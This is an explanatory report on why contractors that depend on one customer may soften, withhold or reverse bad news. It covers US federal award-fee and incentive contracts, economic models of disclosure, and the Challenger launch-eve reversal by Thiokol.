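# Contractors that depend on their customers and their reluctance to report bad news

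## How contractors are paid and what makes them depend on a customer

Supplier dependence is the share of a supplier's income and prospects that one customer can grant or take away. It matters for safety when the supplier learns of a danger and has to report it to that customer. The question is whether the supplier then says less, reports later, or uses weaker words than it would with a customer it didn't depend on.

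Much of the evidence comes from companies that work for the US government, partly because government contracts leave public records and partly because a maker of missiles or rocket motors may have no other buyer. Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets out how a federal agency can pay such a company. The government is rewriting the regulation. *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that virtually all agencies already use the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, although the formal rule was only proposed in September 2026. On incentive and award fees, the new text keeps most of the substance of the older codified version, *Subpart 16.4* (2026).

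### Contract types and who pays for an overrun

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a price at the outset, and the contractor's actual costs do not change it. The contractor therefore keeps the difference if it spends less than it expected and pays for any overrun itself.

Cost-reimbursement contracts put most of that risk on the government, which pays the contractor's allowable costs up to an agreed ceiling. A contractor that exceeds the ceiling without the approval of the government's contracting officer does so at its own risk. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government also pays a fee agreed in advance. If the work costs more than estimated, the government may raise the ceiling and cover the extra cost, but the fee doesn't change, so the contractor does a larger job for the same profit.

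Incentive-fee contracts split the overrun by a formula. The parties agree a target cost, a target profit and the contractor's share, *s*, of any difference between the target and the actual cost:

profit = target profit + *s* × (target cost − actual cost)

Suppose a contract has a target cost of $100 million, a target profit of $8 million and a contractor's share of 20 percent. If the work costs $110 million, the contractor's profit falls by $2 million to $6 million, and the government pays the other $8 million of the overrun. How larger overruns are split depends on the type of contract. A fixed-price incentive contract has a price ceiling, say $120 million. The price reaches that ceiling when costs reach $115 million, and the contractor pays all costs above that, so it loses $10 million if the work costs $130 million. A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract has a minimum fee instead. If the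 minimum is $3 million, the fee stops falling when costs reach $125 million, and the government pays all costs above that.

The customer sets an award fee by judging how well the contractor did over a period of work, instead of applying a formula. Agencies can attach an award fee to a fixed-price contract, but the common form is cost-plus-award-fee, in which the government reimburses costs, sometimes pays a small base fee, and bases the rest of the profit on its evaluation. The government bears most of an overrun here too, though the overrun can lower the contractor's score.

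These differences change what a contractor risks by reporting a fault. A company on a firm-fixed-price contract usually has to pay for the repair, unless the customer orders a change in the work and adjusts the price. A company on a cost-plus contract can often pass the repair bill to the customer and may get more work from it. It risks its fee and the customer's good opinion instead.

Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), made fixed-price contracts the federal default. It also required agency heads to approve large contracts of other types, including those above $100 million at the Defense Department and above $35 million at NASA. The approval rule does not cover research and development or the pre-production development of major systems. Cost-plus contracts will therefore probably stay common in much of the work where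 engineers first encounter a design's dangers.

### How a customer sets an award fee

Before awarding the contract, the agency writes an award-fee plan. The plan sets the pool, which is the most award fee the contractor can earn, and divides it among evaluation periods, which may last six, nine or twelve months or end at a milestone. The agency also lists the criteria, which must relate to cost, schedule and technical performance, and chooses the members of an Award-Fee Board.

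The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described in *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) what the Defense Department did at the end of each period:

1. Officials gave their views of the contractor's work, and the programme's own staff compiled them into a briefing for the board.
2. The board met. The contractor could submit an assessment of itself and address the board.
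3. The board recommended a rating to the Fee-Determining Official, who usually came from outside the programme and who made an initial decision.
4. The contractor could appeal, but only to that same official, who then made the decision final.

The contractor's rating, on a five-level scale, determines how much of the period's fee it earns. "Excellent" earns 91 to 100 percent, "very good" 76 to 90 percent, "good" 51 to 75 percent, "satisfactory" no more than 50 percent, and "unsatisfactory" nothing. *Subpart 16.4* describes both the rating and the method behind it as "unilateral decisions made solely at the discretion of the Government". The regulation also prohibits rollover, a practice agencies once used widely, which let contractors earn in a later period the fee they had failed to earn in an earlier one.

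For many contractors, the whole profit depended on this judgement. GAO took a probability sample of 93 award-fee and incentive-fee contracts active between fiscal years 1999 and 2003, and estimated that about 60 percent of the cost-plus-award-fee contracts paid no base fee. The award fee was most often 7 percent of the contract's value, followed by 10 and 15 percent.

Suppose a contractor has a five-year contract worth about $1 billion, with an award-fee pool of $100 million that the agency has split into ten half-year periods of $10 million each. The regulation leaves the scoring method to the award-fee plan, and this plan uses a weighted score on four criteria. Midway through one period, the contractor reports that a valve may stick. The customer stops testing while engineers redesign the valve, the programme falls behind, and the contractor's schedule score drops from 95 to 60.

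| Criterion | Weight | Score without the delay | Fee | Score with the delay | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 40% | 95 | $3.80m | 95 | $3.80m |
| Schedule | 30% | 95 | $2.85m | 60 | $1.80m |
| Cost control | 20% | 90 | $1.80m | 90 | $1.80m |
| Management | 10% | 90 | $0.90m | 90 | $0.90m |
| Total | 100% | 93.5 | $9.35m | 83 | $8.30m |

The contractor drops from "excellent" to "very good" and loses $1.05 million, about 11 percent of what it would have earned in that half-year. If the schedule score stays at 60 for four periods, the contractor loses $4.2 million. If the board finds the work as a whole below satisfactory, the contractor loses the full $9.35 million for the period.

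In the example, the contractor loses money because its warning causes a delay, which reduces its fee. No criterion penalises the warning itself. The board could reward the contractor's candour with full marks for management, but under these weights that would restore only $100,000. A plan that gave safety reporting its own heavy weight could change this result.

The effect of such a scheme on a real contractor depends on whether the customer actually cuts fees. The Defense Department seldom cut them deeply, and GAO put the median payout at 90 percent of the available award fee. The department has also moved towards setting fees by formula. GAO reported in *Defense Contracting* (2017) that between 2005 and 2015 the department spent more through incentive-fee contracts and less through award-fee contracts.

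### Where the dependence comes from

The current fee is the most visible source of dependence, and the amount at risk has a known limit. In the example, the contractor can lose at most $10 million of fee in any half-year, whatever it reports.

A follow-on contract, the next one for the same work, can be worth far more than the current one. A company that develops an aircraft or a missile hopes to build it, then to build more of it, then to maintain it for decades. Each step is a new decision for the customer. Under *FAR Overhaul*, for example, an agency renewing a contract for a set level of effort has to treat the renewal as a new acquisition with new cost and fee arrangements. The contractor's record counts in the next competition, and the new rules give it little chance to explain a bad mark. According to Wiley, a bidder can answer adverse information about its past performance only in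 exchanges that the agency may decline to hold. What the customer learns about costs on one contract can also affect the price of the next. A Defense Department memorandum of October 2026, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *DOW Backs Contractor Efficiency Gains on Fixed-Price Awards*, lets contractors keep what they save under a fixed price, but the department will take earlier savings into account when it prices later production lots.

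How much the prospect of a follow-on contract influences a contractor depends on the competition. A sole source is the only qualified supplier, as Morton Thiokol was for the space shuttle's booster motors when Challenger was lost in 1986. A second source is a rival that the customer brings in to make the same thing. A sole source that expects to stay one has little reason to fear losing its next contract. Once the customer starts to talk about a second source, it has a great deal to lose, and it may start to worry about how each problem it reports will look beside a competitor's promises.

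The customer's staff can put pressure on a contractor directly, without relying on a contract clause. An official can ask why the contractor is raising a matter so late, demand proof that the contractor does not have, or make clear that a delay would be unwelcome. The contractor's engineers may meet these officials every week, while the fee decision is months away. This pressure is hard to separate from the fee, because the programme staff who want the hardware on time also prepare the briefing the board works from. Having a Fee-Determining Official from outside the programme reduces the staff's influence on the fee but does not remove it.

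A prime contractor holds the contract with the final customer and hires subcontractors for parts of the work. A subcontractor usually reports only to the prime, which sets its price and decides whether to hire it again. A subcontractor that finds a fault may therefore soften its warning to the prime. The warning reaches the final customer only if the prime passes it on, and the prime may soften it further to protect its own fee and follow-on contract.

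### What pulls the other way

Staying silent also carries risks for a contractor, and the law adds to them. In 1988, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the US Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence against injured people who sue over a dangerous design. The contractor has to show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The Fifth Circuit (1993), a federal appeals court, later quoted the Supreme Court's reason for the last condition. Without it, a manufacturer would have some reason to keep quiet, because "conveying that knowledge might disrupt the contract but withholding it would produce no liability".

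The judges were reasoning about incentives and had no measurements of how contractors behave, but they took it as obvious that a warning can endanger a contract, and they shaped the rule to offset that. It does so only partly, because a contractor gets the protection by disclosing dangers it knows of, which gives it no reason to look for others. The Supreme Court has also never settled whether the defence extends beyond military equipment. For statements about money, the government has other remedies, such as the False Claims Act, which lets it recover several times its loss from a company that knowingly bills it falsely.

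Contractors also have reputations to protect. A company that hides a fault which later kills someone may lose all its customers. This risk restrains a supplier with many buyers more than one that depends on a single buyer.

The customer may also depend on the supplier. An agency with a single qualified source can cut its fee but cannot easily switch suppliers, since a new one might need years to qualify. A sole source that understood this could be blunt about bad news. Its employees may still feel less secure, particularly if their bonuses or promotions depend on the current period's score. The customer's programme managers may not want to hear bad news either, because they have promised their superiors a date and a budget.

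### Softening, withholding and reversing

A supplier can fail to pass on bad news in several ways. It can soften a concern by reporting it less strongly than its staff believe it. For example, the engineers may think the valve will probably stick, while the report calls for "further review of valve performance". It can withhold a concern by not reporting it, and a late report counts as withholding until it is made. It can reverse by reporting a concern and then withdrawing it when the customer objects.

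Investigators can find softening by comparing the company's internal messages with what it sent the customer. The customer has no record of withheld news, so withholding usually becomes known only after an accident, a lawsuit or a leak, and any count of known cases will be too low. When a contractor reverses its position, the record shows both positions and the customer's objection between them, so a reversal is the best evidence that the customer had an influence. All three can also be innocent, since engineers may write cautiously because they are unsure, hold a result back until they have repeated the test, or change their minds because the customer had a good argument.

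A contractor's willingness to report bad news also depends on what the news is about. Cost overruns and delays almost always come out when the bills arrive or the delivery date passes, so hiding them mostly postpones their discovery. A hazard may never cause an accident, so a contractor may never be held responsible for keeping quiet about it, which makes silence more tempting. But a hidden hazard can kill people, and engineers who wouldn't object to an optimistic schedule may refuse to sign off on a dangerous part.

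The contract rules also treat cost and safety unequally. Under the FAR, an incentive contract that includes any other incentive must also include an incentive or constraint on cost. No equivalent rule requires an incentive for safety, which usually has to be included under technical performance. Much of the evidence from defence programmes concerns cost and delay, so it directly addresses whether dependent contractors hold back bad news in general, but applies only by analogy to news of danger.

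## When silence pays the supplier: economic models of reporting

Economists have built several models of when a person or company with bad news will report it. The models show how a rational, self-interested supplier can profit from silence, and which changes to a contract might lead it to speak up. They can't show how often real suppliers keep quiet, because they start from assumptions about how people behave.

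### A simple reporting rule

Suppose a supplier learns that a part may fail. If it reports the concern, the customer fixes the part and no failure occurs, but the customer becomes less likely to renew the contract. If it stays silent, it protects the renewal and takes the chance of a failure. A supplier that cares only about money will report when

*p* × *L* > *d* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance that the part fails if nobody fixes it, and *L* is what the supplier itself would lose in a failure. *V* is the profit the supplier expects from a renewal, and *d* is how much reporting lowers its chance of getting one.

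In an invented example, the renewal is worth $75 million to the supplier, and reporting lowers the chance of it by 20 percentage points, so reporting costs the supplier $15 million on average. A failure would cost the supplier $200 million. The supplier therefore reports only if the chance of failure is above 15/200, or 7.5 percent.

The supplier bears only a small part of the harm. Suppose a failure would cost society 5,000 in total, including deaths and lost equipment, while delaying for a repair would cost 10. Reporting is then worthwhile for society whenever the chance of failure is above 10/5,000, or 0.2 percent, but the supplier stays silent when the chance is between 0.2 and 7.5 percent. If the chance is 3 percent, silence creates an expected loss of 150 for society to avoid a delay that costs 10. The supplier still gains, because it avoids a cost of 15 and takes on an expected loss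 of only 6.

The reporting threshold moves a good deal when the figures change.

| Change from the starting case | Supplier reports above |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| A failure costs the supplier 400 instead of 200 | 3.75% |
| The renewal is worth 150 instead of 75 | 15% |
| Reporting lowers the chance of renewal by 2 points instead of 20 | 0.75% |
| Reporting lowers the chance of renewal by 50 points | 18.75% |
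| Reporting also costs 1.05 in award fee | 8.0% |

The last row uses the fee that the contractor with the sticking valve lost in one half-year. This fee barely changes the threshold because the renewal is worth so much more.

The third row probably exaggerates the effect of a valuable renewal, since a failure would usually cost the supplier its renewal as well. Economists have long argued that future business keeps sellers honest. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect later profits. If the supplier's loss of 200 consists of 75 for the lost renewal and 125 for other losses, doubling the renewal's value to 150 raises the loss from a failure to 275 and the threshold to 10.9 percent, rather than 15. The threshold never exceeds 20 percent, the value of *d*,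 however valuable the renewal becomes. Future business therefore gives the supplier a reason to prevent failures, but in this example it adds more to the cost of reporting than to the cost of staying silent.

Liability lowers the threshold by an amount that depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose the supplier loses 100 in any failure and another 400 if investigators prove it knew of the danger. If they have a 25 percent chance of proving it, the expected loss from a failure is 200, as before. At 50 percent, the expected loss is 300 and the threshold falls to 5 percent. If the supplier is sure it won't be found out, the threshold rises to 15 percent.

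The customer may also discover the problem before any failure, through its own tests or a leak. Suppose this has a 20 percent chance of happening before the renewal decision, and that discovery would cut the chance of renewal by 50 percentage points. Silence then costs the supplier 7.5 on average even if nothing fails, and the threshold drops to about 4.7 percent. At a 40 percent chance of discovery, silence costs as much as reporting, and the supplier should report every concern. But a supplier may still gain by hiding a cost overrun that comes out only after the customer has renewed.

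Liability alone could hardly bring the supplier's threshold down to 0.2 percent. The supplier would have to lose 7,500 in a failure, which is more than the total harm, and few companies could pay that much. A supplier with total assets of 300 cannot lose more than 300, so its threshold can't fall below 5 percent.

The rule treats the company as one person, although an engineer and a sales director may have different things to lose. It leaves out conscience and the discomfort of giving bad news, which psychologists call the mum effect. It also assumes that a warning always prevents the failure. If the customer acted on only half of all warnings, the threshold would double to 15 percent, unless the warning itself protected the supplier from liability, as it can under the Supreme Court's *Boyle* decision.

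### Why silence may not protect the supplier

The rule assumes that the customer thinks better of a supplier that says nothing than of one that reports a problem. Two papers from 1981 challenge that assumption. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in the box, and a label may be vague but not false. A buyer who sees a label reading "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Sellers foresee this and state the true number. Economists call this process unravelling, because each seller that discloses makes the remaining silent ones look worse.

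Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best to disclose everything.

A customer deciding on a renewal could reason in the same way. A contractor with clean test results would show them, and one with a small fault would admit it to avoid being mistaken for one with a large fault. The customer would then assume the worst about a contractor that showed nothing. Reporting would no longer lower the chance of renewal compared with silence, so *d* would be zero or negative and the contractor would have no financial reason to hide anything.

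This result needs strong assumptions. The buyer must be able to check the disclosure and must know that the seller has the information, and disclosing must cost little or nothing. Grossman also assumed that the two sides had no long-term relationship, to give the seller the strongest reason to hide the truth. An engineer's suspicion about a valve doesn't fit these assumptions well, because nobody can verify it the way a buyer can count apples.

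When a quality is too expensive to verify, Grossman suggested, a warranty could show buyers that a product is good. A seller that knows its product is good can promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers will distrust a seller that refuses. But he assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. A rocket can also fail because of the weather, another company's parts or the customer's own decisions, so its maker may have honest reasons to refuse a full warranty. The maker may also lack the money to honour one.

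Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In his model, the manager may have nothing to disclose, and investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no news or is hiding bad news. Unravelling therefore stops before every manager who has news discloses it.

An invented example shows how much a contractor could hide. Suppose a design's safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the customer is more willing to renew if it believes the score is higher. The contractor has a 25 percent chance of having no test result yet. If it has one, it can show it or claim to have none. In equilibrium, it hides every score below about 33 and shows every score above. The customer hears nothing half the time. Half of those silences come from contractors with no result, whose designs average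 50, and half from contractors hiding scores that average about 17. The customer therefore expects a silent contractor's design to score about 33, so a contractor with a score of 20 gains by staying silent.

In this example, if *u* is the chance that the contractor has no result, the score below which it stays silent is

100 × √*u* / (1 + √*u*)

When *u* is zero, the contractor discloses everything, as in Grossman's model. But even a small chance that the contractor has no result lets it hide the scores of the most dangerous designs. It hides scores below about 17 when that chance is 4 percent, and below about 9 when it is 1 percent. With safety concerns, the customer seems likely to be much less sure that the contractor has something to report, since it seldom knows whether the contractor has run a certain analysis or whether an engineer has noticed something odd.

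Customers may also be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* reports laboratory experiments in which one player held information that another wanted. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The informed players were mostly right about how the others would react, and those who expected less suspicion withheld more. An agency that buys one new missile in a generation gets little repeated feedback, although its officials are more experienced than laboratory players and can demand documents.

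The law can change what silence means. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled firms that investors can sue for failing to disclose bad news. The threat of lawsuits crowded out disclosures of good news but also reduced inefficient disclosure policies. In the model, stricter law could be an efficient way to get information to investors. But if a customer relies on such a law and takes silence as a sign that all is well, a supplier that doesn't expect to be caught has more to gain by staying silent.

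### Paying for early warnings

A customer could also pay contractors for bad news. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, worked out what this would cost. They wrote mainly about employers and employees, but their model also fits a customer and a contractor:

1. The customer sets the terms of payment.
2. The contractor decides how hard to work, and the customer can't observe its effort.
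3. The contractor privately learns how likely the project is to succeed, and harder work makes good prospects more likely.
4. The contractor tells the customer what it has learned, truthfully or not.
5. The customer cancels the project or lets it finish, and then pays.

Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses. The customer must pay the contractor at least some minimum, so it cannot punish failure with large fines.

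Levitt and Snyder found that the customer doesn't have to pay extra for warnings if its response to them doesn't affect the project's outcome. For example, the customer might license another technology as a backup while the first project continues. It can still see whether the first project succeeds and pay only for success. The contractor's report doesn't affect its pay, so the contractor has no reason to lie.

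Warnings become expensive for the customer when it cancels the project, because nobody then finds out whether the project would have succeeded. To get the contractor to admit trouble, the customer has to pay it something for a cancelled project. That payment also goes to contractors whose projects are in trouble because they didn't work hard, so it gives contractors less reason to work hard.

Another invented example, again in millions of dollars, shows how large this effect can be. The customer gains 100 if the project succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, and working hard costs the contractor 3.2. Midway through the project, the contractor learns which of three kinds it is.

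| Prospect | Chance of success | How often, with hard work | How often, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Doubtful | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Promising | 80% | 60% | 20% |

If the customer never cancels, hard work raises the overall chance of success from 24 to 56 percent. A success bonus of 10 is then just enough to make the contractor work hard, and the customer pays 5.6 on average.

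If the customer wants to cancel both hopeless and doubtful projects, it must pay a contractor that admits trouble at least 40 percent of the bonus, because a contractor with a doubtful project has a 40 percent chance of earning the full bonus by keeping quiet. A contractor with a hopeless project will claim the same payment. Because contractors now earn so much when a project fails, the customer has to raise the bonus to 20 to keep them working. The payment for a cancelled project becomes 8, and average pay rises to 12.8.

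The customer loses 20 on average each time it lets a doubtful project finish. A fifth of projects are doubtful, so cancelling them saves an average of 4 per project, which is less than the extra 7.2 it pays the contractor. The customer would do better to promise to cancel only hopeless projects. It could then go back to a bonus of 10, and a token payment would be enough to get a contractor to admit that a project was hopeless. Levitt and Snyder proved more generally that a customer that wants high effort should commit to continuing some projects on which it expects to lose money.

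Such a promise is hard to keep, because the customer will want to cancel a doubtful project. Levitt and Snyder found that a customer unable to bind itself does worse, and may even do best to forgo early warnings. This problem is probably most serious for safety, because an agency might promise to continue a project that is likely to go over budget but could hardly promise to fly a rocket that its contractor had called dangerous.

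Levitt and Snyder acknowledged that they lacked the systematic data to test the model directly, and they offered anecdotes instead. They suggested, for example, that companies hire outside consultants partly because consultants did not help create the problems they report. A consultant that helps change the company loses this advantage, which may be why such relationships tend to be short.

### Agreeing with the customer and neglecting what it can't measure

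A supplier may also soften a concern. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how subjective evaluation can lead a worker to do this. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and wants an employee to work on a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to the boss's own estimate. An employee who has some idea of that estimate can therefore earn more by moving the report towards it.

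Suppose a programme office believes a valve has a 1 percent chance of sticking, while the contractor's engineers believe the chance is 10 percent. If the office judges the analysis by how reasonable the answer looks, the contractor may report 4 percent. The office learns that the risk is higher than it thought, but still underestimates it.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, however, showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and honest reports. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that firms that encourage yes-men suffer in the market, and that the real problem lies in government, where market pressure is weak or missing. His argument is also theoretical, but it would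 apply to many of the customers in this report, since they are government agencies.

Contracts can also discourage a supplier from looking for dangers at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes remodelling on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail or helpful advice.

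In their model, the contractor will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and doesn't care how it divides that work between the two tasks. The job is worthless to the owner if the unmeasured task gets no attention. If the owner pays a bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all its work into speed and the job loses its value. The owner therefore does best by paying a fixed price with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

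The result is extreme because the contractor in the model stops caring about the unmeasured task once a bonus draws its attention elsewhere, whereas real engineers usually care whether their designs are safe. But the model describes a danger that the reporting rule doesn't address. A contractor that puts its best engineers on meeting a deadline may never discover that a valve can stick, and so have nothing to report or hide.

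### What the models predict for fees, renewals and second sources

Levitt and Snyder's result suggests that an award fee should pay a contractor the most when the project succeeds, less when the customer stops the project because of the contractor's warning, and the least when the contractor gives no warning and the project fails. The award-fee plan in the earlier valve example didn't follow this order. An agency could write a better plan, but the larger the payment for a warning, the less the contractor would lose by doing poor work.

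Prendergast's model fits award fees closely in one respect, because the fee depends on the customer's opinion. It predicts that a contractor's reports will drift towards what officials already believe, especially about risks that no test will settle before the award-fee board meets. The procedure for awarding the fee may limit this drift. Prendergast and Topel argued in *Favoritism in Organizations* that firms respond to biased supervisors by tying pay less to performance and allocating rewards through bureaucratic rules. Requiring a board and a deciding official from outside the programme looks like such a rule. The Defense Department also usually pays out most of the available fee, so contractors have less to gain from agreeing with officials.

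Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that strong incentives on cost and schedule will draw effort away from finding hazards if that work is hard to measure. They mention work by Laffont and Tirole that partly explains cost-plus contracts by a similar concern for quality. A firm-fixed-price contract gives the contractor the strongest reason to cut costs, so the US government's new preference for such contracts could draw more effort away from safety work where agencies can't check it well. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A contractor could follow this advice by putting hazard analysis in a separate team whose pay doesn't depend on the schedule.

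Renewals are harder to design than fees, because an agency can write a payment for early warning into this year's award-fee plan but can't easily promise that other officials will give the contractor credit for it in a competition five years later. The agency can still make silence less useful by listing in the contract the tests that the contractor must run and requiring it to hand over every result. The agency then knows when a result should exist, so the contractor can't pretend to have nothing to disclose, and Grossman's reasoning begins to apply again. This helps less with dangers that nobody thought to test for.

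Under the simple rule, a contractor has more to lose by reporting when the customer has a second source. A contractor with a strong rival could match the row in the table where reporting lowers the chance of renewal by 50 points, and a secure sole source could match the row where it falls by 2. But the rival also gives the customer another source of information. If two companies build the same part and one finds a fault, the customer can ask the other whether it has found it too.

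Levitt and Snyder's model suggests that how the customer uses the second source also matters. If the customer keeps the rival as a backup and lets the first contractor finish, it can still pay the first contractor by results and need not pay extra for an early warning. If the customer moves the work to the rival as soon as it hears of trouble, the first contractor has a reason to hide trouble unless it is compensated.

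Competition can also distort a contractor's advice about which design to choose. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than the customer about several projects. The customer can reject them all and take an outside option, but the adviser ignores what that option is worth to the customer. When the outside option is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards projects that look better to the customer, even if a different one would benefit both the adviser and the customer more. The paper isn't specifically about second sources, but a rival's product could serve as the outside option. A contractor might then pass over a safer design that is harder to sell and recommend a familiar one that the customer is likely to accept.

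## The Challenger inquiries: Thiokol, Rockwell and NASA as customer

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, which supplied most of the thrust at lift-off. Morton Thiokol built the boosters' motors under a contract managed by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The evening before the launch, Thiokol advised Marshall not to launch in the cold weather that was forecast. Marshall's managers objected, and Thiokol withdrew its advice the same night.

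The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, questioned most of the main participants in that evening's calls. Their testimony gives an unusually full record of a supplier reversing its position after a customer objected. It is less clear how far Thiokol's need for NASA's business explains the reversal.

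### Thiokol's business with NASA

Thiokol beat three other companies for the motor contract in 1973 and had been the only supplier since. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*, analysts estimated that NASA's business brought the company $300 million to $400 million a year, and company officials did not dispute the estimate.

NASA bought the motors in batches. Talks about the next batch had begun two weeks before the launch, and Russell Bardos, a NASA manager of shuttle propulsion, thought they would have finished in about two more weeks. The new contract was to run through 1988 and supply 120 motors, enough for 60 flights.

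NASA was also looking for a second source for the booster motors. It had planned to bring one in during the 1970s but dropped the idea twice, first because the shuttle was late and then because it lacked the money. NASA revived the idea in 1984, after several rival manufacturers said that competition could save it millions of dollars. The Los Angeles Times dates NASA's announcement to late December 1985. GAO's *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986) gives the date as 21 January 1986, a week before the launch, when NASA sent its conditions to four interested companies. These may have been two steps in the same decision.

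The conditions protected Thiokol for some years. NASA would reserve at least half of the following batch for Thiokol and guarantee the newcomer only 40 motors. The newcomer would have to pay for its own qualification tests, which the four companies expected to cost between $52 million and $101 million. NASA also expected it to buy its nozzles from Thiokol. But after that batch, the two suppliers would compete for everything.

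Thiokol told NASA it saw no need for a second source. Bardos said the announcement nevertheless helped somewhat to lower Thiokol's asking price in the new talks. If he was right, the company was already reacting to the prospect of a rival in the weeks before the launch.

### The evening of 27 January

Thiokol shipped each motor in four segments, which workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The first ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition, and the second was a backup in case the first failed. After earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had eroded some O-rings and blown soot past the first ring. They worried that cold rubber would be stiffer and seal more slowly.

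NASA, the customer, was the first to raise the weather. Early in the afternoon, a Marshall manager asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the forecast. Thiokol's engineers met and decided that they did, because forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F.

On a first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol said it thought the launch should wait until at least noon. Of the two senior Marshall managers on the line, Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Lovingood later told Reinartz that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz testified that he decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

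A larger group joined a second call at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that the worst soot had appeared after the coldest flight, in January 1985. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot. When the others asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, because he had been trying to get the data since October without success. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the company's conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

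Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's programme manager, for his recommendation. Kilminster, who normally gave Mulloy the company's formal advice, said he could not recommend a launch. Mulloy answered that the data did not change the reasoning on which the shuttle had been flying. He also objected that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. At some point he asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later accepted that he might have used some of those words but could not remember when, and he believed only people in the room with him in Florida had heard them.

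George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was appalled but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Boisjoly thought Hardy was appalled by the recommendation not to launch, but Hardy testified that he had been "somewhat appalled" at how Thiokol interpreted some of its data.

Kilminster asked for five minutes so Thiokol's staff could talk privately, but they took about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not getting through. Mason testified that the group also considered tests in which O-rings had sealed even after engineers cut away up to an eighth of an inch of rubber.

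According to Boisjoly, Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason, Lund and Kilminster, made the decision among themselves. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster faxed it before midnight.

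Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz after the call. He told them he would not want to have to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Later that night the two Marshall managers telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings.

### What the inquiries made of the reversal

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position "at the urging of Marshall" and against the views of its engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer".

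Mulloy denied that Marshall had directed Thiokol to reconsider. He pointed out that Thiokol itself had asked for the private discussion and that nobody at Marshall could hear it. Hardy answered the accusation less directly. He testified that the discussion resembled those before many earlier flights, that everyone had been free to speak, and that he had said he would follow a Thiokol recommendation not to launch. None of this contradicts the Commission, which said that Marshall had urged the reversal but did not say it had ordered it.

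Hardy's promise that Marshall would not overrule Thiokol may even have added to the pressure, because the launch could then go ahead only if Thiokol changed its mind, and its managers had just heard how much Marshall disliked their answer.

Thiokol's people said the company changed its recommendation mainly because the burden of proof had shifted. In normal reviews, Marshall made Thiokol prove that its motors were ready to fly. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he only noticed the switch several days later. Boisjoly said that Marshall's comments had given him the same impression. Since nobody could prove that the seals would fail, Thiokol's managers could call the data inconclusive and recommend a launch, although under the usual rule inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

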